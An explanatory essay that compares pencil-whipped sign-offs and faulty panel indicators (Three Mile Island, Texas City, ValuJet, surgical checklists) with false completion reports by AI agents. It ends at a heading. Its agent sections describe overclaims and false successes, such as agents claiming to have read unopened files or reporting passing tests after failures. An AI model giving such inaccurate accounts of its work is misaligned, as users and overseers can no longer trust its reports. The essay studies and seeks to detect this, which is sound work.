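# Falsified Sign-Offs, Faulty Indicator Lights and False Completion Reports by AI Agents

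## What counts as a false report from a worker, a light and an agent?

A false report is a record, signal or message that wrongly indicates that somebody did something or that a thing is in a certain state. For example, a mechanic initials a step on a work card without having done it. A light on a control panel indicates that a valve is shut when it is open. An AI agent asked to review a folder of files replies that it read all of them, though it never opened some.

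In each case, the recipient sees a report of "done" and has no obvious reason to check it, but the causes of the false reports differ. The mechanic knows what he skipped, whereas the light depends on whatever it is wired to, which may not be the valve. Either could serve as a model for false reports by AI agents, and the choice affects the remedy. A manager who catches a worker signing for skipped checks orders audits and discipline, while an engineer who finds a misleading light changes the wiring.

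### Sign-offs and panel lights

A sign-off is a signature, initial or tick by which a person certifies that a task or check was done. Completing one without doing the work is called pencil-whipping. In *The permanent record*, Goglia (1998), a member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes reviewing enforcement decisions against aircraft mechanics and being surprised by how many concerned work "recorded as completed, but not accomplished". Pencil-whipping can also involve electronic records. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that operators at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had skipped equipment rounds in 2016 and entered data for them in an electronic log, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Proposes Fine* (2018).

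Some false sign-offs involve no plain lie. MECH Magazine (2011), a US Navy maintenance publication, described an inspector who signed off an aircraft repair without looking at it because the operator who ran the aircraft for a test had told him everything checked out. Someone else later noticed that only two fasteners held a panel in place. In *Verification of Plant Records*, a letter of October 1993, the US nuclear regulator (NRC) reported that some plant operators took their signature on a log sheet to mean only that somebody had done the round. It is therefore best to define pencil-whipping by whether the certified work took place, and to treat the signer's intentions separately. The US aviation regulator also takes a strict view and regards pencil-whipping as falsification. According to Shackelford's *Pencil Whipping Has No Business in Aviation*, a law firm's article, good intentions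 do not make the practice acceptable.

An indicator light can give a false report because of the signal it is connected to. Its designer can connect it to a command signal, which shows that an order went out to a device, or to a position signal, which shows what the device did. A light on the command signal is right as long as the device works, possibly for years, but wrong when the device jams. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which investigated the 1979 accident at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant, found that the plant's relief-valve light showed only the command signal.

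### What an agent does and what record it leaves

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as file readers, browsers and databases. Each use of a tool is called a tool call. *How tool use works*, a guide the AI company Anthropic provides to its customers, explains that the model emits a structured request, separate software runs the operation, and the result comes back into the conversation. The model therefore does not open files or send payments itself.

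Suppose a user asks an agent to read the twelve contracts in a folder and list those with an early-termination fee. The model requests the first contract, and the software opens the file and adds its text to the conversation. Working from the instruction and the first contract, the model then requests the second, and so on. At some point, instead of making another request, it writes the user a message that serves as the final report, perhaps "I reviewed all twelve contracts; two carry a fee."

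In this loop, the software adds a file's text to the conversation only when it executes a tool call to read the file. But the agent can write in its final report that it read the file without having made that call, and the user will still receive the report unless somebody has built a check for this.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of tool calls, results and messages, from the outcome, which is the final state of the system the agent was working on. An agent may write in the transcript that it booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

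A nuclear plant's computerized card-key records for its doors are similar to an agent's transcript, and an operator's inspection log is similar to the agent's final report. In March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook station in New Hampshire compared the door records with one operator's log. The operator had logged "SAT", for satisfactory, in some areas that the door records indicated he had not entered, according to the NRC's *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992).

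Door records and tool calls are both coarse. A door record shows that somebody entered a room, but not whether he looked at the gauge. A tool call shows that a file's text came back, but not what the model did with it. An important difference is that an operator writes his log from memory, without the door records in front of him, while an agent's tool calls and their results are normally part of the text from which the model produces its final report.

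### Overclaim and false success

Researchers have checked final reports against the transcript and against the outcome, and the two checks catch different things.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a final report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. Identifying an overclaim requires no inference about intent and does not depend on the quality of the delivered work. If the agent handed part of the job to a helper agent and the helper opened the file, the paper counts the file as opened.

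A false success is an AI agent's claim to have completed a task when the state of the system it was meant to change contradicts that claim. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer about a $686 refund that is not in the database. The claim can also be an entry in a status field, as in one of the two test suites Advani used, where the agent writes "success" or "fail".

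An overclaim and a false success can occur separately. In the twelve-contract example, suppose the agent opens nine contracts, reports reading all twelve, and names the two with a fee. The three unopened contracts happen to have no fee, so the list is correct, but the report is still an overclaim. A second agent has to refund a customer. It sends the request, the payment tool returns "accepted", and the agent tells the customer the refund has gone through. An hour later the payment system drops the request. This is a false success without an overclaim, because the customer doesn't have the money but nothing in the transcript contradicts the agent. An agent that reports a refund without ever sending the request produces both.

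False success can also include honest mistakes. If an agent books the right flight on the wrong date and says the job is complete, its claim is false even though it took every action it reported. The rate of fabrication could therefore be much lower than the rate of false success.

Neither term covers an agent that delivers its list without mentioning the three unopened contracts. Smyth and colleagues call that an omission, and they group omissions with overclaims as "misleading". An agent that says it did not open the contracts makes an admission. Advani's nearest equivalent is an "honest failure", where the agent acknowledges that it could not do what the customer asked.

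Researchers disagree somewhat about how false reports by agents relate to hallucination, the usual word for a model's false or unsupported statements. Smyth and colleagues keep the two apart because a hallucination is judged against the input or knowledge of the world, and an overclaim against the agent's own tool records. Advani is willing to view false success as hallucination about task completion, but triggered by tool outputs and the state of the system. The label matters little, but the choice of what to check against determines which failures a study can find.

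### Three situations that end in "done"

Knowing that a report is an overclaim or a false success does not settle how the agent got there. At least three situations can end in the same word:

- Nobody attempted the work. The mechanic never picked up the wrench. The agent's transcript contains no request for the file.
- Somebody attempted the work, it failed, and nobody looked. An operator presses "close", walks off and logs the valve as closed. An agent starts a backup job and reports the backup complete without checking that a backup exists.
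- Somebody attempted the work, it failed, and the failure was in plain view. A technician gets a reading outside the limits and writes down one inside them. An agent runs a set of software tests, gets back three failures, and reports that all the tests pass.

For an agent, "in plain view" means that a tool result contained evidence of the failure. Whether the model used that evidence is a separate question that is harder to answer.

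It works better to classify individual claims than whole jobs, because one job can fit more than one category. In January 1992, two technicians at Vogtle tested part of the system that shuts the reactor down, failed to follow the procedure properly, and then made up the data for the calibration sheet, as the NRC recounted that April. They had attempted some of the work, but the invented data certified measurements that nobody took. An agent's report can also mix categories. "The backup is complete and I verified it" contains two claims. The first may be a case of failure that nobody checked for. The second, if the transcript shows no check, reports work that the agent never attempted.

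A light on a command signal produces its typical error in only one of these three situations, when the device fails and no reading comes back. Workers can make false reports in all three. Overclaims arise when the agent never attempted the work or when the failure was in plain view, because only then does the transcript contradict the report. When nobody looked, the claim can be exposed only by checking the state of the system. So it is quite possible that each comparison is right about a different kind of false report, and any reading of the evidence has to allow for that.

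### Four tests for the two comparisons

The sign-off comparison and the light comparison lead to different predictions about where false reports concentrate, whether incentives and pressure change them, what evidence the reporter had, and which remedies work. An agent "responds to pressure" if its rate of false reports changes when the pressure does, so the sign-off comparison can apply to agents without assuming they have motives or feelings.

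If agents' false reports resemble pencil-whipping, they should be most common where the work is long and repetitive and a skipped item is hard to notice. The NRC noted in its 1993 letter that when nuclear operators had several rounds to do in one shift, several plants found a generally rigorous first tour and a much less formal second one. For an agent, the equivalent would be the hundred-and-fiftieth file in a folder of two hundred. A light's errors depend on whether a command can fail without any reading of the result coming back, not on how many rounds came before. The light comparison therefore predicts false reports about submitted forms, started jobs and sent payments, but few about reading files, since the text of a file either comes back or does not. Long tasks also contain more commands that can fail silently, so a rise in false reports with length fits both comparisons unless one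 knows which claims were false.

Production pressure is the push to deliver output on time when doing every required check would delay it. DOM Magazine's *Your Signature* describes two occasions when others pressured its writer, then a young aircraft mechanic, to sign off items. If an agent's false reports are like a worker's falsified sign-offs, they should become more common as this pressure rises and less common as the risk of getting caught rises. A deadline does not affect whether an indicator light gives a false report.

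Agents are a harder case because incentives can affect them both during training and during a task. In training, a grader (a program, model or person) scores the agent's work, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Later, a user may put pressure on the trained agent by saying that the answer is due in ten minutes. Evidence from training can fit both comparisons, since a grader that scores only the final report and gives high marks for "all twelve reviewed" resembles both a supervisor who pays for signed cards and an engineer who connected a lamp to the wrong wire. Pressure during the task is better evidence, because it should raise the rate of false reports if the agent is like the worker and leave the rate unchanged if the agent is like the light.

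The contrast is sharper on whether evidence against the report was available. A mechanic who skipped a step remembers skipping it, though some workers lack such evidence, such as the Navy inspector who had only another man's word. If false reports by agents are like false sign-offs, the agent should usually have had the contradicting evidence. If they are like faulty lights, the evidence should never have reached it. This is easier to study in agents than in people, because anyone with the transcript can look for a contradiction in what the model received before it wrote the final report. An error message is explicit, but to notice an unopened file the model would have to compare the list of files with its own requests. A report of success straight after an error message should therefore count more in favour of the sign-off comparison than a claim of full coverage with a few files missing.

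According to the NRC, nuclear plants' remedies included making sure that people understood what their signatures meant, auditing practice in the field, and checking that workers could finish their rounds in the time allowed. Plants also disciplined the individuals involved. If an agent's false report is like a falsified sign-off, then smaller workloads, instructions that spell out what "reviewed" means, training that penalizes false claims, and audits against the transcript should all help. If it is like a faulty indicator light, those measures should help little, and better feedback, from tools that return the actual state of the system after each command, should help a lot.

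Independent verification, which checks the work itself without relying on the first report, should catch false reports whichever comparison is right, so its success would not favour either one. Builders could learn more by improving an agent's feedback and changing nothing else. Most of the false reports should then stop if the light comparison is right, but many should continue if the sign-off comparison is right, since a worker can write down a false number even when his gauge works.

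## How does an indicator light come to show something false?

When an operator in a control room turns a switch to close a valve, the switch sends an electric command signal to a motor or other drive, which moves the valve. A sensor then detects the valve's position and sends a position signal back to a lamp on the panel. If the lamp is wired to the command signal instead, it responds before the valve moves.

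### What a break does at each link

A command lamp shows the command sent to a valve, so if the valve jams open when commanded to close, the lamp still shows "closed". A position lamp correctly shows "open" because it responds to the valve's actual position. An AI agent can make a mistake similar to the command lamp's error by treating a sent refund request as a finished refund.

If the valve closes properly but its position sensor fails, the position lamp may be wrong while the command lamp is right. *Position Indication Circuitry*, a training text for nuclear plant staff, lists several types of position sensor, including limit switches and reed switches, which are simple on/off devices. A limit switch trips when a moving part reaches the end of its travel. If the switch sticks in the tripped position after the valve closes, the lamp will still show the valve as closed when it opens.

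A cut wire or a burnt-out bulb leaves the lamp dark. If a dark lamp means "closed" on that panel, an open valve then appears closed. Designers can avoid this by fitting one lamp for "open" and another for "closed", so that two dark lamps indicate a fault.

Operators can also miss a light that is correct. During the Three Mile Island accident, two lights correctly showed that valves were closed on the emergency water lines to the steam generators. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Nobody discovered for eight minutes that the emergency water wasn't getting through.

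### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

Around 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying the steam generators at the plant's second reactor stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system climbed to 2,255 pounds per square inch. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, opened as it should have, and steam and water flowed out through a drain pipe. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped to 2,205, the point at which the valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

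The valve was pilot-operated, meaning electricity worked only a small pilot valve and steam pressure moved the main one. The power could therefore go off on schedule while the main valve stayed open. The panel light showed that the power had gone off, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island described the light as showing the signal sent to the valve, which it did accurately. The NRC writes instead, in its summary of the accident, that instruments indicated a closed valve, which is how a person at the panel would naturally read the light.

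The operators' mistaken belief affected how they read other instruments. The water level in the pressurizer was rising, which they took to mean that the system had plenty of water. In fact, water in the reactor was boiling, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute, which the operators cut to less than 100. According to the President's Commission, the core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

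Other evidence indicated that the valve was open. The drain pipe below it reached 285°F, and one of the plant's emergency procedures gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But the pipe normally ran hot because the relief valve or another valve nearby had been leaking slightly. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered a reading of around 230°F and attributed it to heat left over from the valve's expected opening. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, but it was one of more than a hundred alarms in the early stages of the accident, and the printer that listed them was running over an hour behind.

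The operators closed a backup valve at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. The system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity, in the first 100 minutes.

The President's Commission found that the same relief valve had stuck open about a year earlier and that the plant added the light in response. However, the light could not show whether the valve was stuck.

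After the accident, the US nuclear regulator required every plant with an operating licence, and every applicant for one, to show the position of these relief and safety valves in the control room, according to NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. One way to sense directly that a valve is open is to use a sensor on the outside to detect the noise of fluid rushing through it. EPRI's *Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position* (1980), an interim report for the US electricity industry's research institute, dealt with this method within a year of the accident.

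Direct sensing is harder for some valves than for others. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, explains that some valves, including those moved by the process fluid, have no external stem for a sensor to track. Plants have used sound-based imaging to follow the parts inside, but a thick valve body can interfere, as one about four inches thick did at the Pilgrim plant. A position signal may therefore depend on an indirect measurement that can fail in its own ways.

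### A level gauge that ended up measuring density

At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, the break came at the sensor. On March 23, 2005, operators were restarting a 170-foot tower that separates lighter from heavier hydrocarbons. They pumped liquid in for more than three hours with almost none coming out, while the level gauge showed a slowly falling level. The tower overflowed, and the liquid vaporized and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the investigation report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, reconstructed the true levels afterwards:

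| Time | Gauge reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. It worked by means of a displacer, a weight that hangs in the liquid. The liquid buoys the displacer up, and the instrument converts this upward force into a level. If the liquid covers the displacer to a height *h*, the force depends on *h* multiplied by the liquid's density, ρ. An instrument calibrated for a density ρ₀ therefore shows:

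reading = (ρ / ρ₀) × *h*

This works only while part of the displacer is above the liquid. Once the liquid covers its full length, *L*, the force stops growing, and the reading becomes (ρ / ρ₀) × *L*, which changes only with the liquid's density, not its level. AIChE (2007), the US professional body for chemical engineers, explained in a safety bulletin that this happened at Texas City. As operators heated the tower, the liquid became less dense and the reading fell. By this formula, the fall from 97 per cent at the start of the morning's filling to 78 per cent would correspond to a liquid about a fifth less dense.

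The CSB also found that the instrument was not calibrated for the actual density of the liquid at operating temperature, probably because the refinery had not kept its data sheets up to date. The control board operator had no reason to find the readings strange, since he expected the level to drop as the tower heated up.

The tower had other level instruments. A separate switch should have set off an alarm at 7.9 feet, but worn and misaligned parts had jammed it. The operator took its silence as confirmation that the level was fine. A glass window for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for several years. A second sensor is a weak safeguard if nobody tests it, because a broken alarm is as silent as a working one at a normal level. It should also work on a different principle from the first, since a second displacer at the same height would have given a falling reading too.

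Comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out would have been a different kind of check, but the control system showed the two figures on separate screens and did not calculate the balance. The outflow figure was also wrong. At 10:10 a.m. it read 4,100 barrels a day, although the outlet valve was shut and probably nothing was leaving. But about 20,000 barrels a day were going in, so comparing even the faulty figure with the inflow would have indicated that the tower was filling up.

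At both plants, the error came from how the equipment worked. Anyone who knew the wiring at Three Mile Island could have predicted what the light would do if the valve stuck, and anyone who knew how the Texas City displacer worked could have predicted that its reading would fall as the overfull tower warmed. Nobody gained from either error, and a bonus, threat or deadline would not have changed the Texas City gauge's reading of 78 per cent. An instrument that measured the level over the tower's full height, or a working second instrument of another kind, would have corrected it.

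People's interests did affect how long the faulty instruments stayed in service. Before the restart, operations staff reported that the level gauge needed repair, but BP supervisors put the job off because they judged that the maintenance schedule left too little time. The startup procedure also called for a check of all alarms and instruments. Technicians began testing the critical alarms the day before the explosion, but a supervisor told them there was no time to continue. According to the CSB, that supervisor then initialled the procedure to certify that the checks were complete. A full check should have covered the jammed switch, so the false sign-off helped keep a faulty instrument in use.

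### The falsified leak-rate tests at Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island also had false records. Some leakage from a reactor's cooling system is normal, but the plant's licence conditions limited leakage from unidentified sources to one gallon a minute. If leakage exceeded that limit, operators had to begin shutting the reactor down and finish within 24 hours. During steady operation they had to test for leakage at least every 72 hours.

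Harold Hartman, a control room operator at the plant until April 1979, described the test as an hour-long comparison of the water going into the system with the water staff detected coming out. The valves were leaking, and the crew had trouble getting a result below the limit. *Three Mile Island Nuclear Generating Station Unit 2* (Hayes, 1984), a report from the NRC's Office of Investigations, describes what Hartman and others said they did about it.

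One method was to add water during the test to the make-up tank, which feeds the cooling system, and leave the addition out of the calculation. Suppose the system loses 90 gallons in an hour, or 1.5 gallons a minute. If an operator adds 60 gallons without recording it, the measured loss is 30 gallons, or half a gallon a minute, and the test passes. The procedure required staff to avoid adding water during a test and, if they had to add some, to account for it on a data sheet.

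Operators also added hydrogen to the same tank. The plant had an innocent reason to keep hydrogen on hand, because it used the gas to protect its pipes from oxidation. Hydrogen adds no water, so it presumably worked by disturbing the tank's level reading.

Staff also threw away failed results. The procedure allowed them to repeat a test if the result was too high, but the plant's rules required them to keep test records for five years and list the failures.

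The evidence for deliberate falsification is good, although the NRC's inquiry was incomplete. Hartman first told the agency in May 1979, but it opened an investigation only after he repeated his account on television the following March. Interviewers then questioned the 15 other licensed operators. At first none admitted falsifying a test or being pressured to get good results, but they acknowledged that staff threw away bad results with their immediate supervisors' approval. In longer interviews with seven of them, three admitted adding hydrogen to influence the results and four denied taking part. The operators as a group then refused further interviews. The NRC's preliminary technical analysis confirmed that water and hydrogen had been added to the tank during tests.

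It is less clear how much management knew. The three who admitted adding hydrogen told investigators that their immediate supervisors knew about it and accepted it. Four supervisors denied knowing of any falsification or pressing anyone to act improperly, though all four knew that staff discarded bad results.

A federal grand jury indicted the operating company, Metropolitan Edison, in November 1983. The indictment had 11 counts and alleged a pattern of violations from before October 18, 1978 until the accident, according to the NZPA news agency report *Three Mile Island company accused*. The company pleaded guilty to one count on February 29, 1984, and no contest to six (ABA Journal, *Feb. 29, 1984*).

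The leak-rate figures were false for different reasons from the relief-valve light. Hartman said that his supervisors' usual instruction was to "get a good one", and that he falsified a test only when someone was watching him closely and he had to have a result by 6 a.m. By his account, the false figures depended on pressure to produce a result, whereas the light would have given the same indication whenever the valve stuck. The falsified results also all understated the leak, since nobody had a reason to make it look larger. The operators who added hydrogen to pass a test knew what they had done, unlike those who were misled by the light in March 1979.

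The contrast is imperfect because the leak test may have measured leaks poorly. One allegation the NRC compiled was that the computer program for calculating leak rates was unreliable and often gave unrealistic results. Staff who distrust a measurement will find it easier to throw away results they dislike. A better program would have removed that excuse, but it would not have stopped the leaks or changed the one-gallon limit.

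The position indicators that the NRC required after the accident would have exposed a stuck relief valve, but direct sensing alone would not have prevented false leak-rate results. The leak-rate test already used measurements of the water in the system, and operators got passing figures by interfering with what the instruments measured.

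## How often do workers sign for work they did not do?

The false leak-rate results at Three Mile Island became known because an operator, Harold Hartman, described them. A falsified test sheet looks much like a genuine one, so finding a false sign-off takes a second source of information, such as an observer in the room, a sensor, another set of records or the worker's own admission. Different sources reveal different false sign-offs, and people often look where they already suspect a problem, so nobody has an overall rate, and averaging the published figures would not produce one. The figures do show that records can differ greatly from the work done in ordinary workplaces.

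### Observers in the operating theatre

Much of the best evidence concerns the surgical safety checklist. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the surgical team is supposed to go through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. For instance, the team confirms the patient's identity and the operation, and discusses the expected blood loss. Somebody then marks the checklist as done. Because much of the work is talking, anyone in the room can hear whether it happened.

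Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021) report in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* that patient notes at their hospital showed 100 per cent compliance with the checklist, but observers who watched operations found 3.5 per cent compliance.

To close the gap at the hospital, in Adelaide, Brown and colleagues replaced the paper checklist with a reusable laminated form, ran an education and marketing campaign for the professions involved, coached particular staff and adjusted the process in response to comments. Observers carried out five audits in all, and compliance rose to 63 per cent. An audit of the notes could not have detected this improvement, because the notes had shown 100 per cent compliance from the start.

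Other comparisons had similar results. *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* (Giles, Munn and colleagues, 2017) drew on trained observers at 11 hospitals and an audit of medical records. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) cites a British study of 294 operations at five hospitals. In Alberta, Canada, the health service sent in observers after hospitals had reported using the checklist almost every time, according to the online magazine Healthy Debate.

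| Setting | Recorded or self-reported | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Adelaide hospital (Brown and colleagues) | 100% compliance | 3.5% compliance |
| 11 Australian hospitals (Giles and colleagues) | 86% of items completed | 27% of items completed |
| Five UK hospitals (cited by Biffl and colleagues) | Checklist used in 95% of operations | All information communicated in 55% |
| Alberta (Healthy Debate) | Checklist used in nearly 100% of operations | Properly completed in 41% |

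Alberta then audited every month and sent each hospital its results, and the observed rate passed 90 per cent by 2014. Ontario relied on hospitals' own reports, which put compliance at 92 to 100 per cent. A study of the policy there, led by the surgeon David Urbach, found no significant effect on deaths or complications. Urbach thought Ontario's surgical care might already have been too good for a large improvement. Others suspected that many teams were not really using the checklist. The self-reported figures cannot show whether teams used it, because they would be the same in either case.

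The observed percentages are hard to compare because observers counted different things. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, studied a children's hospital. According to Biffl and colleagues, the hospital's records showed the pre-incision part of the checklist as complete every time. Staff had actually skipped most of the items or not addressed them as designed. Levy and colleagues blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist.

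Levy also worked on a later study, Rogers, Kao and colleagues' *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (2014), in which observers recorded both the share of items done and whether the whole list was completed in each operation. At the start, teams did 30 per cent of the items on a 14-item list and never completed the whole list correctly. After two years of workshops, a redesigned checklist and report cards, they did 96 per cent of the items but completed the whole list in only 61 per cent of operations.

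Simple arithmetic accounts for much of that difference. If a team does each item with probability *p*, and missing one item makes it no likelier to miss another, it completes a list of *n* items with probability:

*p*ⁿ

With *p* at 0.96 and *n* at 14, the formula gives 56 per cent of lists complete, close to the 61 per cent that observers found. It is rough, because omissions tend to cluster in the same operations. For the middle of the study, when teams did 78 per cent of the items, it gives 3 per cent of lists complete, but observers found 19 per cent.

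By the same formula, a team that did 84 per cent of the items on a 19-item list, on average, would complete the whole list less than 4 per cent of the time. So if the Adelaide figure of 3.5 per cent counted only fully completed checklists, staff there may have ignored the checklist, or they may have done most of it and nearly always missed something.

### What staff skipped and what they ticked

Biffl and colleagues show which items staff skipped, using observations of 854 operations at ten Colorado hospitals between September 2012 and April 2013. The observers were generally theatre staff with no part in the operation. They watched without the team's knowledge, so the team was less likely to behave better for the audit.

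Teams confirmed the patient and the procedure in at least 95 per cent of operations and, where it applied, the site of the surgery in 91 per cent. They discussed expected blood loss in 19 per cent and the length of the operation in 16 per cent. The pattern was similar in the Australian hospitals, where teams confirmed the patient 99 per cent of the time but completed only 27 per cent of the items overall. A team that ticked the whole form would usually have done the checks that prevent surgery on the wrong person, but would also have been signing for several checks it had not done.

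Biffl and colleagues suspected that surgeons skipped items that seemed irrelevant to a routine operation. They could not test this because the observers had not recorded how complex each case was.

Observers can also count work as missing when somebody did it elsewhere. The Colorado teams reviewed the pre-anaesthetic items for fewer than half of patients, but anaesthetists commonly see patients in a holding area just before they go into theatre, and some of the missing checks may have happened there. The checklist still required the team to go through the items together, so a tick could falsely record that discussion even if someone had done the medical check.

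Interviews partly explain the false ticks. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 29 nurses, 13 surgeons and 9 anaesthetists across Canada in 2011. Most said teams reviewed the checklist incompletely and inconsistently. Several said staff marked it as complete when it was not. One surgeon explained that "if some part of the checklist were done then it's considered complete".

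The form can make it difficult to keep an accurate record. An anaesthetist told Gagliardi and colleagues that nurses had three check boxes on the electronic patient record, presumably one for each stage. If the team covers half the items at one stage, neither ticking the box nor leaving it empty is accurate.

The gap between notes and observation therefore includes several cases that comparing the two cannot separate. In some operations nobody goes through the list at all. In others the team does part of it and someone ticks the box for the whole. A team can also go through every item while hardly anybody listens, and 9 per cent of the Colorado observers reported that most of the team did not pay attention. The person who ticks the box may know that the tick is false, may believe that half the list is enough, or may tick from habit.

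The interviews cannot be used to estimate the proportions either. Gagliardi and colleagues invited 913 people and interviewed 51, and those who agreed to talk about the checklist may have had stronger views on it than those who did not.

### Sensors in nursing homes and hospitals

Watching a patient around the clock is much harder than spending a few minutes watching staff complete a checklist. People who cannot move themselves can develop pressure ulcers, so many guidelines recommend that staff turn them every two hours. A motion sensor can check whether they are turned at night and between an observer's visits.

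Health Quality Ontario cites research by Bates-Jensen and colleagues, who used hourly observation and sensors on residents' thighs and found that staff turned residents less often than every two hours. This shows that care fell short of guidelines. It doesn't show whether the charts were also false, because staff may have recorded only the turns they did.

*Accuracy of nursing home medical record information about care-process delivery* (Schnelle, Bates-Jensen and colleagues, 2004) argued that records of daily care might be so inaccurate that even well-meant efforts to improve care would fail. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Home Care and Medical-Record Accuracy* (Schnelle, Osterweil and Simmons, 2005) said that such records support an "illusion of care consistent with regulations". A fully completed chart gives a manager no reason to ask whether the residents need more help.

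Schnelle, Osterweil and Simmons wanted inspectors and quality staff to observe care independently of the charts, but they criticized the observation methods then in use for not following scientific principles of measurement. Sensors are also limited. A thigh sensor detects that a resident's leg has moved, but it may take an observer to tell whether a nurse helped or the resident shifted alone.

Records can also leave out work that staff did. Rose, Cooley and colleagues reviewed 105 patient records at a 148-bed rural hospital for *Increasing Nursing Documentation Efficiency with Wearable Sensors for Pressure Injury Prevention* (2022). The records contained 31 per cent of the expected entries for turning patients when nurses charted by hand in early 2018, and 82 per cent when wearable sensors made entries automatically in the same months of 2019 and 2020. The average interval between recorded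 turns fell from 6.6 hours to 2.4.

Some of the difference was probably work that nurses had done and never written down. But the two periods involved different patients, and nurses may have turned patients more often once the patients were wearing sensors. Given the study, it is still risky to treat a missing entry as proof that the work was not done. An audit that compares only totals can also miss false entries, because two turns that a nurse charted but never made would cancel out two that she made but never charted.

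### Door records at nuclear plants

Investigators could use card-key records at nuclear plants to check rounds logged months or years earlier. After the shift superintendent at Seabrook found one operator's false entries in March 1992, a review team searched records going back to the plant's full-power licence. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the team found further discrepancies, some involving licensed operators.

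Other plants then made their own checks. At Millstone, several operators had logged rounds they had not completed. Oyster Creek found false entries through random comparisons already under way. Haddam Neck had found none by that April. At least one person across Seabrook, Millstone and Oyster Creek lost his job, and others resigned or were suspended.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then had inspectors investigate plants nationwide. In October 1993 it reported that about 30 of the country's roughly 70 nuclear plant sites had at least one mismatch between door records and logs. The people responsible for incomplete or inaccurate records included contractors who were supposed to patrol for fires and technicians who monitored radiation.

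"At least one mismatch" gives little idea of how many entries were false, because the chance of finding one depends on how many entries a plant checks. If a fraction *f* of entries is false and the plant checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one entry in a thousand is false, checking 500 entries gives a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. The chance is the same if one in a hundred is false and only 50 are checked. Either rate would fit the observed result of about 30 sites out of 70, or 43 per cent, though the second rate is ten times the first. The agency warned against comparing plants, which differed in how many areas had computerized doors and in how many entries they reviewed. Some plants also greatly expanded their reviews after finding a first discrepancy.

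Even where there was a mismatch, a colleague may have done the round while the person who signed was elsewhere, given how some operators understood their signatures.

At least 13 operators were involved in the 2016 Vogtle case, on multiple occasions over three months, according to an NRC statement that Paradies (2018) quotes. The problem went beyond one careless operator, but judging how common it was would also require the total number of operators and rounds.

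### What aircraft mechanics admit

Surveys can reveal false sign-offs that nobody observed or recorded. In the late 1990s, Alan Hobbs and Ann Williamson surveyed licensed aircraft maintenance engineers in Australia, and more than 30 per cent acknowledged signing off a task before it was complete.

That figure is a share of engineers, and the share of sign-offs that are false could be far smaller. Suppose each engineer signs for 1,000 tasks a year. If a third of them sign early once a year, one sign-off in 3,000 is false. If they do it every week, the rate is about one in 60. Engineers could lose their licence for signing early, which gives respondents a reason not to admit it, so the true share of engineers may be higher.

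Signing early is also different from never doing the job. An engineer may initial the card half an hour before fitting the last part. The sign-off is false until the part is fitted, and it stays false if a phone call or the end of the shift interrupts the work. An inspector who examined the aircraft the next morning would usually find nothing wrong, so a survey can reveal a habit that an inspection misses.

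### The oxygen generators on ValuJet Flight 592

Some false sign-offs get a full investigation only because people died. On May 11, 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire soon after leaving Miami for Atlanta and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

The fire started in the forward cargo hold, among chemical oxygen generators, the canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks. When a firing pin strikes, a chemical reaction inside the canister releases oxygen and a lot of heat. ValuJet had hired a contractor, SabreTech, to overhaul some second-hand jets, and its mechanics had removed old generators from them. The work card required the mechanics to put a safety cap over the firing pin of any generator that had not been used up.

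SabreTech did not have the safety caps for the oxygen generators. Mechanics signed the work cards anyway, and the uncapped generators went into cardboard boxes. A clerk prepared the boxes for return to ValuJet with paperwork that described the generators as empty, and the boxes went into the hold of Flight 592.

The mechanics had done much of the work they signed for, removing the old generators and installing new ones. The one step they falsely signed for, fitting the caps, made no difference to the jets they were working on. If they had left that step unsigned and noted that there were no caps, somebody might have gone to find some. But the false signatures were only part of the cause. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed SabreTech's handling and labelling of the generators, ValuJet's poor oversight of its contractor, and the failure of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)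 to require smoke detection and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold.

In December 1999 a federal jury convicted SabreTech of mishandling hazardous materials and failing to train its staff, but acquitted the company and two former employees of conspiring to falsify records. An appeals court later overturned every conviction except the one for training. Although prosecutors did not prove a conspiracy to falsify the records, the caps were missing.

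### Boeing's 787 inspections in 2024

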